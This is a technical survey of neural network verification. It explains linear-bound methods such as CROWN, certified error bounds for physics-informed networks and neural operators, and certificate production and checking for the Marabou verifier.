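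Having few inputs helps because most on/off patterns then never occur. A network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs has about 10³⁰ conceivable patterns, but each ReLU switches along a straight line in the plane, and 100 lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 pieces. In general, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) states that the number of pieces grows at most like n^((ℓ−1)d) for a network with d inputs and ℓ layers, with up to n neurons in each hidden layer. The paper also proves that, under another standard assumption, going through all the pieces is essentially the best possible method in the worst case. Because d is in the exponent, even a few more inputs can greatly increase the number of pieces.

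### Smooth activations

CROWN also works for smooth activations such as tanh and sine, given a line above the curve and a line below it over the range of the input z. Where z is positive, tanh bends downwards, so a tangent lies above the curve and the chord joining the ends of the range lies below it. Where z is negative, the chord lies above and a tangent lies below. If the range crosses zero, Zhang and colleagues draw the upper line from the curve's value at the left end of the range, tangent to the curve at a positive z.

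Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, give a recipe that works for almost any activation f. Pick any slope m, then raise the line mz just enough to clear the curve, by

b = max of f(z) − mz over l ≤ z ≤ u.

The maximum occurs at an end of the range or where the slope of f equals m. For tanh, the slope equals m at z = ±artanh(√(1 − m)). (The paper's formula mistakenly has arctan.) On the range from −1 to 1, the chord has slope m = 0.762, which gives tanh(z) ≤ 0.762z + 0.082 and, by symmetry, tanh(z) ≥ 0.762z − 0.082. Every slope has a valid offset, so the verifier can tune the slopes as in α-CROWN.

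On a tanh network with six layers of 500 neurons, this recipe proved 21 of 100 robustness claims and α-CROWN proved 20. The gain is larger for activations that have no hand-made bounding lines, such as Mish. On an image classifier that uses Mish, the recipe proved 66 claims and α-CROWN proved 6.

One split makes a ReLU exactly linear on both sides, but a curved activation such as tanh is still curved after a split. In the tanh example, the two lines are 0.164 apart, and splitting at zero halves this distance if the slope stays the same. Further splits shrink the gap but never close it. A verifier can therefore prove a claim that holds with a margin, but it may keep splitting forever if the true maximum exactly equals the limit.

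*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that verifying exact claims about networks with tanh and similar activations is equivalent to deciding formulas with the exponential function, a problem that Alfred Tarski posed. As of April 2026, nobody knew whether any algorithm can solve it. Scientific specifications usually have a tolerance, however, and even a small one makes verification decidable. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), verification with a tolerance is NP-complete for tanh and the other common smooth activations.

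Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, extended branch and bound to smooth functions. Their method, GenBaB, prepares a table of good splitting points for each function, because the middle of the range is often a poor choice. This matters most for sine, because over a range of several periods its best straight-line bounds are close to the constants −1 and 1, which give almost no information about how the output depends on the input. On a sine network with four layers of 100 neurons, the share of hard claims proved rose from 4% without splitting to 60%. Most of the gain came from a better rule for choosing which neuron to split, since splitting with an older rule and always in the middle reached only 9%.

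GenBaB also proved 22 of the 23 claims in an early version of the power-flow benchmark, and a quick attack refuted the other. Without splitting, it proved 16.

### Choosing a method

When a network has only a few inputs, it is often best to split the input region. A smaller box narrows the range of every neuron, whatever its activation. In the running example, cutting x₁ at 0.5 and 0.75 gives three boxes, and CROWN's upper bounds on y are about 3.33, 3.3 and 3.4, which proves the claim without splitting any neuron. Input splitting suits PINNs, which often have only position and time as inputs, although bounding the residual also requires bounds on derivatives, which the next section covers. The method scales badly with the number of inputs, since cutting the range of each of 20 inputs in half produces about a million boxes. Only inputs that vary need to be split, and in the bearing network's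 robustness claims only a few readings vary.

When many inputs vary, splitting neurons usually works better than splitting inputs. For a small ReLU network, one can also use a mixed-integer solver, which gives each unstable neuron an on/off variable and searches for the exact optimum. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that leading tools switch between these approaches. PyRAT, for instance, splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

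How far to go depends on the time available. In Kern and colleagues' tests on the tanh network, α-CROWN's starting lines proved 10 of the 100 claims in 19 seconds in total, and tuning the slopes proved 20 in about an hour. It makes sense to search briefly for a counterexample first, since finding one makes a proof attempt unnecessary, then to try CROWN, then tuned slopes, and to leave branch and bound for the claims that remain. If the network has smooth activations, the user should also check that the verifier can split them, because some verifiers can split only ReLUs.

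### Reading "unknown"

A verifier that stops without a proof or a counterexample reports "unknown" or a timeout. This is not evidence that the network fails. For example, CROWN without splitting would return "unknown" for the true claim that y stays below 3.5.

The same thing happens with larger, real networks. Wang and colleagues tested an image classifier on 1,000 images to see whether small changes to each image could alter the answer. CROWN proved that the answer could not change for 15.8% of the images. β-CROWN proved this for 72.7%, and attacks showed that no method could exceed 73.2%, so most of the claims that CROWN left open were true. On another network in the same tests, β-CROWN proved 69.9% of the claims and attacks set an upper limit of 84.2%, which left about one claim in seven undecided.

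An "unknown" result is still useful if the tool reports its best bound. In the example, the tool has proved that y ≤ 4, which is enough for an engineer whose real limit is 4.2. Otherwise the user can allow more time, try a tighter method, or prove the property on a smaller region and treat the rest separately. A wrong "proved" does far more harm than an "unknown", so the 2025 competition awarded 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown", and −150 for a wrong one. Such errors seem to happen. Shi and colleagues noticed that an earlier study had reported proofs for 96 images on a network where at most 92 were provable, because attacks had succeeded on the others.

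## Bounding the error of a network that solves a differential equation

Training a physics-informed neural network (PINN) reduces the residual of its equation only at a finite set of points, so a low training loss does not guarantee that the network is close to the true solution.

Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026) show in *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* that a function can have zero training loss and still be far from the solution. Their example is the equation f(x) = 0 for x between 0 and 1, whose only solution is zero everywhere. The training points are 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. A function that is zero at each training point, climbs to 1 within a distance of 2⁻ⁿ, and stays at 1 until it drops to zero at the next training point has a training loss of exactly zero. With n = 10, this function is below 1 only within about 0.001 of a training point, and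 its average is 0.99. Adding training points doesn't help, because the width of each dip shrinks faster than the number of dips grows.

The same construction works when the equation contains a derivative. For example, u′ = 0 with u(0) = 0 has the solution zero. A candidate whose derivative is the function above satisfies the equation at every training point, but it climbs almost steadily and reaches 0.99 at the end of the interval. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Anwer, Chenaud and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that one can change a candidate's value at any point outside the training set by any amount without changing its loss. A particular network may be unable to represent the altered function, but one cannot tell this from the loss.

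Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, examined a published PINN for the diffusion-sorption equation, which describes how contaminants move through groundwater. They evaluated its squared residual at 10,000 random points and found a maximum of 0.0011. With a million points, the maximum was 21.09.

A proof has to bound the residual at every point of the domain, and then show how large the error can be given that bound.

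### Bounding the residual everywhere

A residual contains derivatives of the network. For Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid motion in one dimension, it is

u_t + u·u_x − (0.01/π)·u_xx,

where the subscripts stand for derivatives in time and space. A verifier therefore needs guaranteed bounds on the derivatives as well as on u. Eiras and colleagues' method, ∂-CROWN, first released in 2023, extends the linear bounds of CROWN to first and second derivatives.

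The derivatives of a network follow from the chain rule, one layer at a time. Let z be the values that enter a layer, W its weights, y = Wz + b the inputs to its activations, and σ the activation. If D stands for the derivative with respect to one of the network's inputs, then

Dσ(y) = σ′(y)·(W Dz),

D²σ(y) = σ″(y)·(W Dz)² + σ′(y)·(W D²z).

At the start, Dz is 1 for the chosen input and 0 for the others, and D²z is 0. CROWN gives a range for each y. Over that range, ∂-CROWN bounds σ′ and σ″ above and below by straight lines, just as CROWN bounds σ.

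Products of two unknown quantities, such as u·u_x in Burgers' equation, need one more device. If a is at least a₀ and b is at least b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

ab ≥ a₀b + b₀a − a₀b₀.

The right-hand side is linear in a and b. Three similar inequalities use the other ends of the two ranges. The verifier ends up with two linear functions of time and position that enclose the residual, and it can easily compute their extremes on any box.

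A network with a single tanh neuron shows the benefit of lines over plain intervals. The equation u′ = −u with u(0) = 1 has the solution exp(−t). Suppose the network is û(t) = 1 − tanh t, which has the right starting value. Since the derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh², the residual is

r = û′ + û = tanh²t − tanh t.

For t between 0 and 0.5, it lies between −0.249 and 0. Interval arithmetic puts û between 0.538 and 1, and û′ between −1 and −0.786, so it can only place r between −0.462 and 0.214. Straight-line bounds on tanh and tanh² keep the dependence on t, and combining them gives

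−0.065 − 0.480t ≤ r ≤ −0.497t,

which places r between −0.305 and 0.

Splitting the domain into smaller boxes tightens these bounds further, and ∂-CROWN depends heavily on this splitting. The method samples the residual, finds the box whose certified bound lies furthest outside the sampled range, splits that box into smaller ones, and repeats. For each residual in the table below, Eiras and colleagues used two million splits. The networks had five to eight hidden layers of 20 to 100 neurons, and all the computation ran on a laptop. The paper reports squared residuals, and the table gives their square roots.

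| Equation | Largest residual at 10,000 points | Largest at 1,000,000 points | Certified bound | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.035 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 3.2 days |
| Schrödinger | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.075 | 14 days |
| Allen-Cahn | 3.28 | 3.28 | 3.29 | 7.8 days |
| Diffusion-sorption | 0.033 | 4.59 | 4.62 | 28 days |

The last two bounds are within 1% of the largest sampled value, so they can hardly be improved. The first two could be too large by a factor of two to three. The boundary and initial conditions were much quicker to certify, taking at most about 40 minutes each.

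Most of the running time was spent splitting the domain into smaller pieces. After 10,000 seconds, just under three hours, the bound for Burgers' equation was still 3.6. In the same time, interval arithmetic and a general-purpose implementation of linear bounds gave looser bounds of 53 and 13, respectively.

Residuals of different equations are not comparable, because their size depends on how the equation is scaled. The network for the Allen-Cahn equation, which models how the components of an alloy separate, has a residual above 3 somewhere, but the reported mean error of its solution was 0.008. Eiras and colleagues do not bound the solution error, but for Burgers' equation they compared networks from different stages of training with a conventional solver and found that the largest residual and the largest error tended to fall together.

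Some error estimates use an average of the residual instead of its maximum. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) encloses a network and its first two derivatives in intervals, box by box, and from these computes guaranteed bounds on the integral of a power of the residual. (A later section describes how TorchLean checks a residual bound inside Lean.)

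### From a small residual to a small error

The second step needs a stability estimate, an inequality stating that the solution error is at most a constant times the residual. The constant comes from the equation, and a poorly chosen estimate can make it so large that the error bound is too loose to be useful, even when the residual bound is small.

Take u′ = −u again, now for t between 0 and 10, with an exact starting value and a certified residual of at most 0.001. Let d be the difference between the network and the true solution. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

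d′ = −d + r, with d(0) = 0.

The standard general-purpose estimate, Gronwall's inequality, uses only the Lipschitz constant L of the equation's right-hand side, which is the most that side can change per unit change in u. Here L is 1. The size of d then grows at a rate of at most L·|d| + 0.001, so after time T

|d| ≤ 0.001·(exp(LT) − 1)/L.

For T = 10 this is 22. The true solution never exceeds 1, so the bound is useless.

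A better estimate uses the minus sign. The equation for d has the exact solution

d(t) = ∫₀ᵗ exp(−(t − s))·r(s) ds,

in which the effect of each past residual fades exponentially. The integral is at most 0.001·(1 − exp(−t)), so the error never reaches 0.001. The second bound is about 22,000 times smaller than the first, for the same network and the same residual.

No estimate based on the Lipschitz constant L alone can improve on Gronwall's inequality here, because it must also cover the equation u′ = u. That equation has the same constant, L = 1, and a constant residual of 0.001 there does produce an error of 22 at t = 10.

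For t up to 0.5, the single-neuron network's residual is at most 0.305 in size, so its error is at most 0.305·(1 − exp(−0.5)), or about 0.120. The actual error at t = 0.5 is 0.069.

Even the better estimate may be too loose for some purposes. At t = 10 the true solution has fallen to 0.000045, so an error of 0.001 would be 22 times the solution. A user who needs relative accuracy has to ask for a residual that shrinks with the solution.

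### Certified errors for standard equations

Mukherjee and colleagues prove a theorem that connects training points to solution error. It assumes that the equation has a unique solution and a stability constant. It then bounds the error by a constant times

(largest residual at the training points) + ω(δ),

where δ is the greatest distance from any point of the domain to the nearest training point, and ω(δ) limits how much the residual can change over that distance. (The theorem's statement defines ω through the network's output, but the proof uses the residual, which is the quantity that matters.)

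A useful ω exists only if the candidate functions belong to a compact set. In this setting, a shared limit on their slopes and a bound on their values at one point are enough. This condition rules out the counterexample at the start of this section, whose slopes of 2ⁿ have no common limit. If no slope could exceed 5 and the training points were 0.01 apart, a function that was zero at every training point could rise to at most 0.025 between them. For a differential equation, the limit must also cover the derivatives in the residual.

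So far, researchers have only tested by experiment whether trained networks satisfy the condition. Mukherjee and colleagues computed upper bounds on the steepness for one family of networks trained on a heat equation. With 3,000 training points, the bound fell from 5,357 for 800 neurons to 204 for 6,400. This is encouraging but does not prove that trained networks satisfy the condition.

A verifier makes the condition unnecessary for any single network. Once it has bounded the residual over the whole domain, including between training points, the error bound no longer includes ω. The error is then at most the stability constant times the certified residual, plus a contribution from the boundary and the starting time.

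Poisson's equation on a unit square shows where such a constant comes from. The equation is Δu = f, where Δ adds up the second derivatives in the two directions. Suppose the residual is at most R, and compare the error with the function

w = R·(½ − s²)/4,

where s is the distance from the centre of the square. This dome satisfies Δw = −R, is never negative on the square, and peaks at R/8 in the centre. If d is the network's error, then Δ(d − w) is never negative, and a function with that property takes its largest value on the boundary. So d is at most the largest boundary error plus R/8, and the same argument works for −d.

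The certified residual was 0.0321 and the certified boundary error 0.000017, which gives an error bound of 0.0040. The error measured against the known exact solution was 0.0018. The solution peaks at 0.051, so the certified bound is about 8% of the peak.

Mukherjee and colleagues certified five partial differential equations in this way. The reference errors come from an exact solution or, for Allen-Cahn, from a conventional solver. Some errors are maxima and others are mean-square values, so the rows are not directly comparable.

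| Equation | Certified residual | Certified error bound | Reference error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 0.0321 | 0.0040 | 0.0018 |
| Heat | 0.0032 | 0.0035 | 0.0027 |
| Wave | 0.000072 | 0.00047 | 0.00025 |
| Allen-Cahn | 0.0228 | 0.041 | 0.022 |
| Linear elasticity | 0.0051 | 0.0155 | 0.0106 |

(The paper's own table seems to have swapped the residual and boundary columns for the last two equations. Its error bounds follow from its formulas only with the values given here.)

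The bounds are 1.3 to 2.2 times the reference errors, which is close enough to be useful. Certifying each residual took 34 to 80 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, with the domain cut into 100 × 100 boxes. But these problems are easy, since each has only two inputs and all but the Allen-Cahn network had a single hidden layer.

The results were weaker for the Van der Pol oscillator, an ordinary differential equation with no simple damping to exploit. The certified bound on the interval from 0 to 1 was about 54 times the reference error in the least stiff case and 190 times in the stiffest. Mukherjee and colleagues got even these bounds only by cutting the interval into short pieces and estimating the Lipschitz constant separately on each. They note that a Lipschitz constant of 5 over a time of 2 already multiplies errors by exp(10), or about 22,000.

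The estimate for the Allen-Cahn equation also applies to the network that Eiras and colleagues certified. Their version of the equation has a reaction rate of 5 instead of 1, so the estimate multiplies the residual by (exp(5) − 1)/5, about 29, and the error at the starting time by exp(5), about 148. With a certified residual of 3.29 and a starting error of 0.040, the resulting bound on the root-mean-square error is 103, even ignoring a small mismatch at the boundary. The true solution stays between −1 and 1, so the residual bound gives no useful information about the solution, even though it is within 1% of the best possible.

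### Lyapunov functions and optimal control

Control problems often have damping built in, because a good controller steers the system towards a target. An earlier section introduced Lyapunov functions, which decrease at every step and so prove that a system settles down. In continuous time, where the state moves according to x′ = f(x), one can find such a function V by solving

∇V(x)·f(x) = −ω(x).

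The function ω is chosen to be zero at the target and positive elsewhere. The left-hand side is the rate at which V changes along the motion, so V(x) is the integral of ω over time as the system moves from x to the target.

Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, observes that the error of an approximation V̂ equals the residual r added up along the same path. If |r(x)| ≤ ε·ω(x) at every point of a region that the system never leaves, then

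|V̂(x) − V(x)| ≤ ε·V(x).

The true V is unknown, but the error is also at most ε/(1 − ε) times V̂(x), which anyone can compute.

A fixed limit on the residual would not be enough. The system approaches its target without ever reaching it, so even a small residual can keep adding up forever. In Liu's example for x′ = −x, the residual can be made as small as one likes and shrinks to zero at the target, but so slowly that its sum along the path is infinite.

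The solution of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation for optimal control gives the lowest possible cost of bringing the system to the target from each state, and the best action follows from its slope. Liu proves that a relative residual bound again gives a relative error bound. It also ensures that the cost of a controller based on the approximation V̂ exceeds the optimal cost by at most a fraction 2ε/(1 − ε) of the optimal cost.

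Liu tested both results on an inverted pendulum, which has two state variables, using networks with 400 hidden neurons. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines the two methods from the previous section, proved ε = 0.000033 for the Lyapunov equation and ε = 0.00022 for the HJB equation, in about two minutes each. The second ε means the controller's cost is within 0.044% of the optimum.

Both sides of |r| ≤ ε·ω go to zero near the target, so a verifier with slightly loose bounds keeps finding apparent counterexamples. Within a distance of 0.1 of the target, Liu therefore bounded the second derivatives of the residual instead. This is sufficient when the residual and its slope are exactly zero at the target, which a small correction to the network ensures.

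Larger networks gave better bounds but took longer. Going from 100 to 800 neurons reduced ε for the Lyapunov equation from 0.0016 to 0.000018 and raised the time from 23 to 487 seconds. Liu expects verification to remain difficult for systems with more state variables.

Verifiers also need a bounded region, but random disturbances can push a system arbitrarily far. *Convergence of kernel and neural-network methods for Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations on unbounded domains* (2026) addresses this for problems that end at a fixed time T. While the state stays inside a large ball, the residual adds at most T times its maximum there to the error, and the mismatch at the final time adds at most its own maximum. Paths that leave the ball add only an exponentially small term, provided the approximation's derivatives do not grow too fast.

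### Networks defined on a mesh

Another way to avoid unexpected behavior between training points is to have the network output values only at the nodes of a mesh and to interpolate linearly between them, as in the networks Anwer and colleagues study. The finite-element method, a standard way to solve differential equations, finds its nodal values by solving a linear system AU = b. Substituting the network's values for U gives a residual r = AU − b, a finite list of numbers that a computer can evaluate in full.

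The difference between the network's values and the finite-element solution is exactly A⁻¹r. At a chosen point, the difference is a weighted sum of the entries of r, and finding the weights takes one more linear solve.

This measures the distance to the discrete solution, not to the true solution of the differential equation. The distance between those two solutions needs a separate bound, which depends on the mesh. Anwer and colleagues give a fully computable one for a class of one-dimensional problems. For −u″ = 1 on the interval from 0 to 1, with u = 0 at both ends and mesh cells of width h, their formula limits the finite-element error at the midpoint to √½·h/π, or about 0.225h. With 100 cells, the limit is about 0.00225, while the true solution at the midpoint is 0.125. The formula is conservative here because the finite-element solution of this particular equation is exact at the nodes.

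In two or three dimensions, a bound on the error at a single point can get worse as the mesh gets finer if it uses only the overall size of r. A bound on the average over a small ball of fixed radius is less prone to this, and such an average may be closer to what a sensor measures.

Subtracting A⁻¹r from the network's answer gives the finite-element solution. For a single linear problem, a user might as well run the finite-element program, and Anwer and colleagues claim no advantage there. They see a use for the method when one network supplies approximate solutions for many loads or shapes and a bound on A⁻¹r that takes less computation is good enough.

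### Equations that amplify errors

For u′ = −u, a better estimate made the error bound useful. No estimate can do the same for a chaotic system, because the system itself amplifies small differences. Two nearly identical states move apart exponentially until they are as different as any two typical states. A residual acts like a small push at every moment, so its effects grow in the same way.

Suppose the difference between two solutions grows like exp(t). An error of one part in a million then grows as large as the solution itself after about 14 units of time. Making the residual a thousand times smaller adds only about 7 units. At any realistic level of accuracy, a certificate can therefore cover only a short forecast.

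Turbulent flow is harder to bound, because the available estimates also overstate how fast errors grow. The usual energy estimate for an incompressible fluid lets errors grow by a factor of exp(GT) over a time T, where G is the steepest velocity gradient in the flow. With a gradient of 100 per second, the factor after one second is about 10⁴³. Ordinary computer arithmetic carries about 16 digits, so it cannot reliably represent a residual small enough to give a useful bound.

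A verifier can still bound the residual of such a network, which shows how closely the network follows the equation at each moment. Engineers often want only averages, such as the mean drag on a wing, which can be predictable even when the detailed flow is not. Certifying an average would require a theorem about how the average responds to a residual, and the estimates in this section do not provide one. A proof about a particular flow, such as the Euler solution mentioned earlier, needs a stability argument specific to that flow.

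Some equations have no stability constant because they have more than one solution. A ruler squeezed from both ends can bend to the left or to the right, and both shapes satisfy the same equation. A network that found the wrong shape could have a residual of zero. The user has to add a condition that picks out the intended solution, or prove a bound that holds only near it.

### Neural operators

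A PINN solves one problem, but a trained neural operator can serve a whole family of equations. It takes a description of a problem, such as the material properties and shape of a part, and returns the solution. A certificate for the operator itself would have to cover every problem in the family. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026) mentions work that attempts this by propagating bounds through the operator for whole sets of input functions. Dovelos's method certifies one prediction at a time and does not need the network's weights.

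The test problem is a metal electrode in contact with heart tissue. The operator takes the ratio of two electrical conductivities and the length of the electrode, and returns two fields, a voltage and a current. A final step sets the voltage to its exact values on the electrode and the ground, and the current conserves charge exactly by construction. In the true solution, the current at each point also equals the conductivity times the voltage gradient. A classical theorem bounds the error of both predicted fields by how much they deviate from this equality, measured as energy, so the bound needs no separate stability constant.

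The first version of the operator had a median error of only 0.36 millivolts on one test, in a field of one volt, but the certified intervals for the electrode's impedance (its resistance to current) were over a thousand times as wide as the impedance itself. The grid had cells as thin as one nanometre, and an error of 0.1 millivolts in the voltage across such a cell creates a false electric field of 100,000 volts per metre. As with the function at the start of this section, small errors at the grid points did not guarantee small errors in the slopes between them.

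Dovelos then moved the output to a mesh of triangles that is very fine only at the corners of the electrode. This shrank the intervals to between 2.8% and 5.1% of the impedance without retraining. Dovelos next doubled the operator's wave components in each direction and trained it further on the energy of the error. The intervals were then 0.57% to 0.84% of the impedance in all 12 tests inside the training range. In earlier runs with fewer wave components, increasing the training set from 64 to 256 solutions had made almost no difference.

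In eight tests outside the training range, the intervals were still valid but wide, so a user could see that those predictions were unreliable. The problem is linear, does not change with time, and has only two input parameters. Mukherjee and colleagues say their own error bounds do not yet cover operators.

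## Producing a proof and checking it with a small program

In the two-input network used earlier, the output y never exceeds 3, and splitting on the sign of one neuron was enough to prove that y stays below 3.5. A verifier turns that argument into a certificate by recording it in a form that a small program can check by arithmetic alone. The verifier Marabou records a tree of cases and, for each case, a list of numbers called a Farkas vector.

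### A certificate with two cases

The network computes z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₂ − x₁, applies a ReLU to each to get f₁ and f₂, and returns y = f₁ + 2f₂. Marabou gives each ReLU an extra variable, a = f − z, which is the amount by which its output exceeds its input. This amount is never negative. If the ReLU is active (z ≥ 0), then a = 0. If it is inactive (z ≤ 0), then f = 0. The network becomes five equations:

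1. 2x₁ + x₂ − z₁ = 0
2. x₂ − x₁ − z₂ = 0
3. f₁ + 2f₂ − y = 0
4. f₁ − z₁ − a₁ = 0
5. f₂ − z₂ − a₂ = 0

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so z₁ is never negative, the first ReLU is always active, and a₁ = 0. To prove that y stays below 3.5, the verifier assumes the opposite, y ≥ 3.5, and shows that no values satisfy all the constraints.

Suppose first that the second ReLU is active, so that a₂ = 0. Multiply the five equations by 1, 2, 1, −1 and −2, and add them up. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

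3x₂ − y + a₁ + 2a₂ = 0.

But 3x₂ is at most 3, y is at least 3.5, and a₁ and a₂ are both zero, so the left-hand side is at most −0.5 and cannot be zero. This case is therefore impossible.

Now suppose that the second ReLU is inactive, so that f₂ = 0. The weights 1, 0, 1, −1 and 0 give

2x₁ + x₂ + 2f₂ − y + a₁ = 0,

and the left-hand side is at most 2 + 1 + 0 − 3.5 + 0 = −0.5. This case is impossible too.

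The two lists of weights are the Farkas vectors. By Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem about linear constraints, if a set of linear equations and bounds has no solution, some list of weights shows the contradiction in this way. Every case that linear arithmetic can refute therefore has a short proof, with one number per equation.

The full certificate is a tree. Its root holds the equations, the bounds and the list of ReLUs. Each branching point records which ReLU the verifier split, and each leaf holds a Farkas vector. The checker confirms that the root matches the query and that the two branches at each split are the two states of a ReLU in the network, so every input falls in at least one branch. At each leaf, it forms the weighted sum, replaces each variable by its upper bound if its coefficient is positive and by its lower bound if it is negative, and confirms that the total is below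 zero. These steps require no division, which is a common source of numerical trouble.

A wrong vector cannot make the checker accept a false claim. If a bug changed the second weight in the active case from 2 to 1, the sum would become x₁ + 2x₂ + z₂ − y + a₁ + 2a₂. Its upper limit is 0.5, so the checker would reject the leaf.

### How Marabou finds the weights

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* introduced this method in 2022. Marabou solves linear constraints with the simplex method, which repeatedly adds multiples of equations to one another. The proof-producing version records these multiples, which give the Farkas vector when the solver reaches a contradiction.

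The solver also tightens the bounds on variables, often thousands of times, and storing a separate proof for each tightening would take too much memory. Marabou instead stores two vectors per variable to justify its current lower and upper bounds, one for each, and updates them when a bound improves.

Some bounds do not follow from the equations. For example, a₁ = 0 depends on the definition of a ReLU, since the linear constraints alone allow a₁ to be as large as 3. Marabou stores such bounds as lemmas. Each lemma comes with a vector for the bound it starts from and the name of the rule that leads to the new bound. The checker accepts only rules on a fixed list.

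Without the lemma, the two weighted sums above could be as large as 2.5, so neither would prove anything. The verifier would have to split the first ReLU as well. The extra case is easy to refute, since with f₁ = 0 the third equation alone gives 2f₂ − y, which is at most −1.5. But in a large network, such extra splits can multiply the number of cases.

The 2022 paper tested the method on 180 queries about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Marabou found no counterexample for 113 of them, and their proof trees had over 1.46 million leaves in total. Only 77 leaves failed the check, but a certificate passes only if all its leaves do, so 97 of the 113 certificates passed. An independent logic solver, cvc5, then proved that none of the 77 failed leaves contained a counterexample, taking under 20 seconds for each. Marabou's answers were therefore correct despite the faulty vectors, and a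 slower, more exact solver can repair a certificate that has only a few bad leaves.

Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. The true overhead is probably higher, because the experiments ran without the bound-tightening routines that could not yet record proofs.

### A checker with its own proof

The checker in those experiments was part of Marabou. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that it is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results. In the example, the margin of −0.5 is large enough to tolerate rounding errors. If the true total were zero and rounding made it slightly negative, the checker could accept an invalid proof for that leaf.

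Desmartin and colleagues rewrote the checker in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so that the program they run is the same one they prove correct. The checker uses exact arithmetic. They proved that if it accepts a tree, no values satisfy the equations, bounds and ReLU constraints at the tree's root.

The proof follows the structure of the tree. At a leaf, it needs only the easy half of Farkas' lemma, that there is no solution if a suitable vector exists. The verifier relies on the harder half, that a vector exists for every impossible case, but the checker does not. At a split, Desmartin and colleagues proved that any solution of the parent problem is also a solution in one of the two branches. This holds for splits on a ReLU and for splits on whether a variable lies above or below some number. Induction then extends the result from the leaves to the root.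 Imandra found many of the steps automatically, and the part about Farkas' lemma took nearly 200 lines.

Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on two networks. The first has 137 ReLUs and predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The second has 32 ReLUs and steers a robot. Marabou produced 293 proofs for the first network and 213 for the second, and the researchers evaluated those smaller than 5 megabytes.

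| | Collision network | Robot network |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs | 137 | 32 |
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Average time to verify | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Average time to check in C++ | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Average time to check in Imandra | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted every proof. The Imandra checker took between four and five times as long as Marabou took to find the proofs, and roughly a thousand to eight thousand times as long as the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowness to exact arithmetic and to their use of simple lists, which are easy to reason about but slow to search. They expect faster data structures to help considerably.

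Checking times were similar for the two networks, although one was four times as large as the other. Desmartin and colleagues suggest that checking time may depend on verification time rather than network size. The evidence for this is weak, because they chose queries that Marabou could solve quickly and left out the largest proofs.

The more serious limitation is that Desmartin and colleagues had to switch off Marabou's lemmas. The Imandra program can process lemmas, but nobody has yet proved that part of it correct. Without lemmas, the two-input example would need three leaves instead of two. The researchers call lemmas key to handling larger queries, so for now a user has to choose between the checker that has been proved correct and the version of Marabou that scales better.

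### Making proofs smaller

With lemmas enabled, a proof can become very large because Marabou stores each lemma as soon as it derives it, before it is clear whether the proof will use it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step method for removing the unnecessary lemmas.

The first step works backwards from each leaf to find the lemmas it depends on. A weighted sum uses the upper bounds of variables with positive coefficients and the lower bounds of those with negative coefficients. If a lemma supplied one of these bounds, the method keeps it and traces the lemmas used in its proof. It deletes any lemma that no leaf depends on, directly or through other lemmas. In the active case of the example, z₂ does not appear in the final sum, so the method could delete a lemma that had tightened the range of z₂.

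The second step uses spare margin to drop lemmas. If a leaf's total is well below zero, the proof may still work with some of the original, looser bounds. The method starts with the lemmas that contribute least to the total and drops them for as long as the total stays negative. In the example, dropping a₁ = 0 would raise the total by 3, which is more than the margin of 0.5, so that lemma has to stay. A variant of this step also considers how many other lemmas each deletion would make unnecessary.

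The table shows this variant's results, averaged over the queries that every version of the method solved. The number of vectors includes both leaves and lemmas.

| Benchmark | Vectors per proof, before | After | Checking time, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66.4 s | 8.2 s |
| Safety certificates for controllers (cersyve) | 163,592 | 51,493 | 13.8 s | 2.8 s |
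| Image classifier (CORA) | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 s | 365 s |
| Wine classifier (MaxLeaky) | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |
| Sentence classifier (SafeNLP) | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |

Proofs shrank by 37–82%, while the time to produce them rose by at most 20%. On the image classifier, checking an original proof took longer than the average verification run of 1,278 seconds.

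Smaller proofs also let Marabou finish more queries. Without minimisation, 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries ran out of memory on machines with 16 gigabytes. The first minimisation step alone eliminated these failures and raised the number of proved properties from 82 to 107, although 29 queries now ran out of time. All these networks are small. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, and Isac and colleagues say they included every competition benchmark on which the proof-producing Marabou scales reasonably well.

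These tests used only Marabou's own C++ checker. Isac and colleagues plan to extend the Imandra checker to handle lemmas and to measure the savings with that checker, which takes much longer to check each vector.

### Proofs through a smaller network

Another way to shorten a proof is to prove the property for a simpler network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* proposes certificates with two parts. One shows that the simpler network has the property, and the other shows that its possible outputs do include all those of the original.

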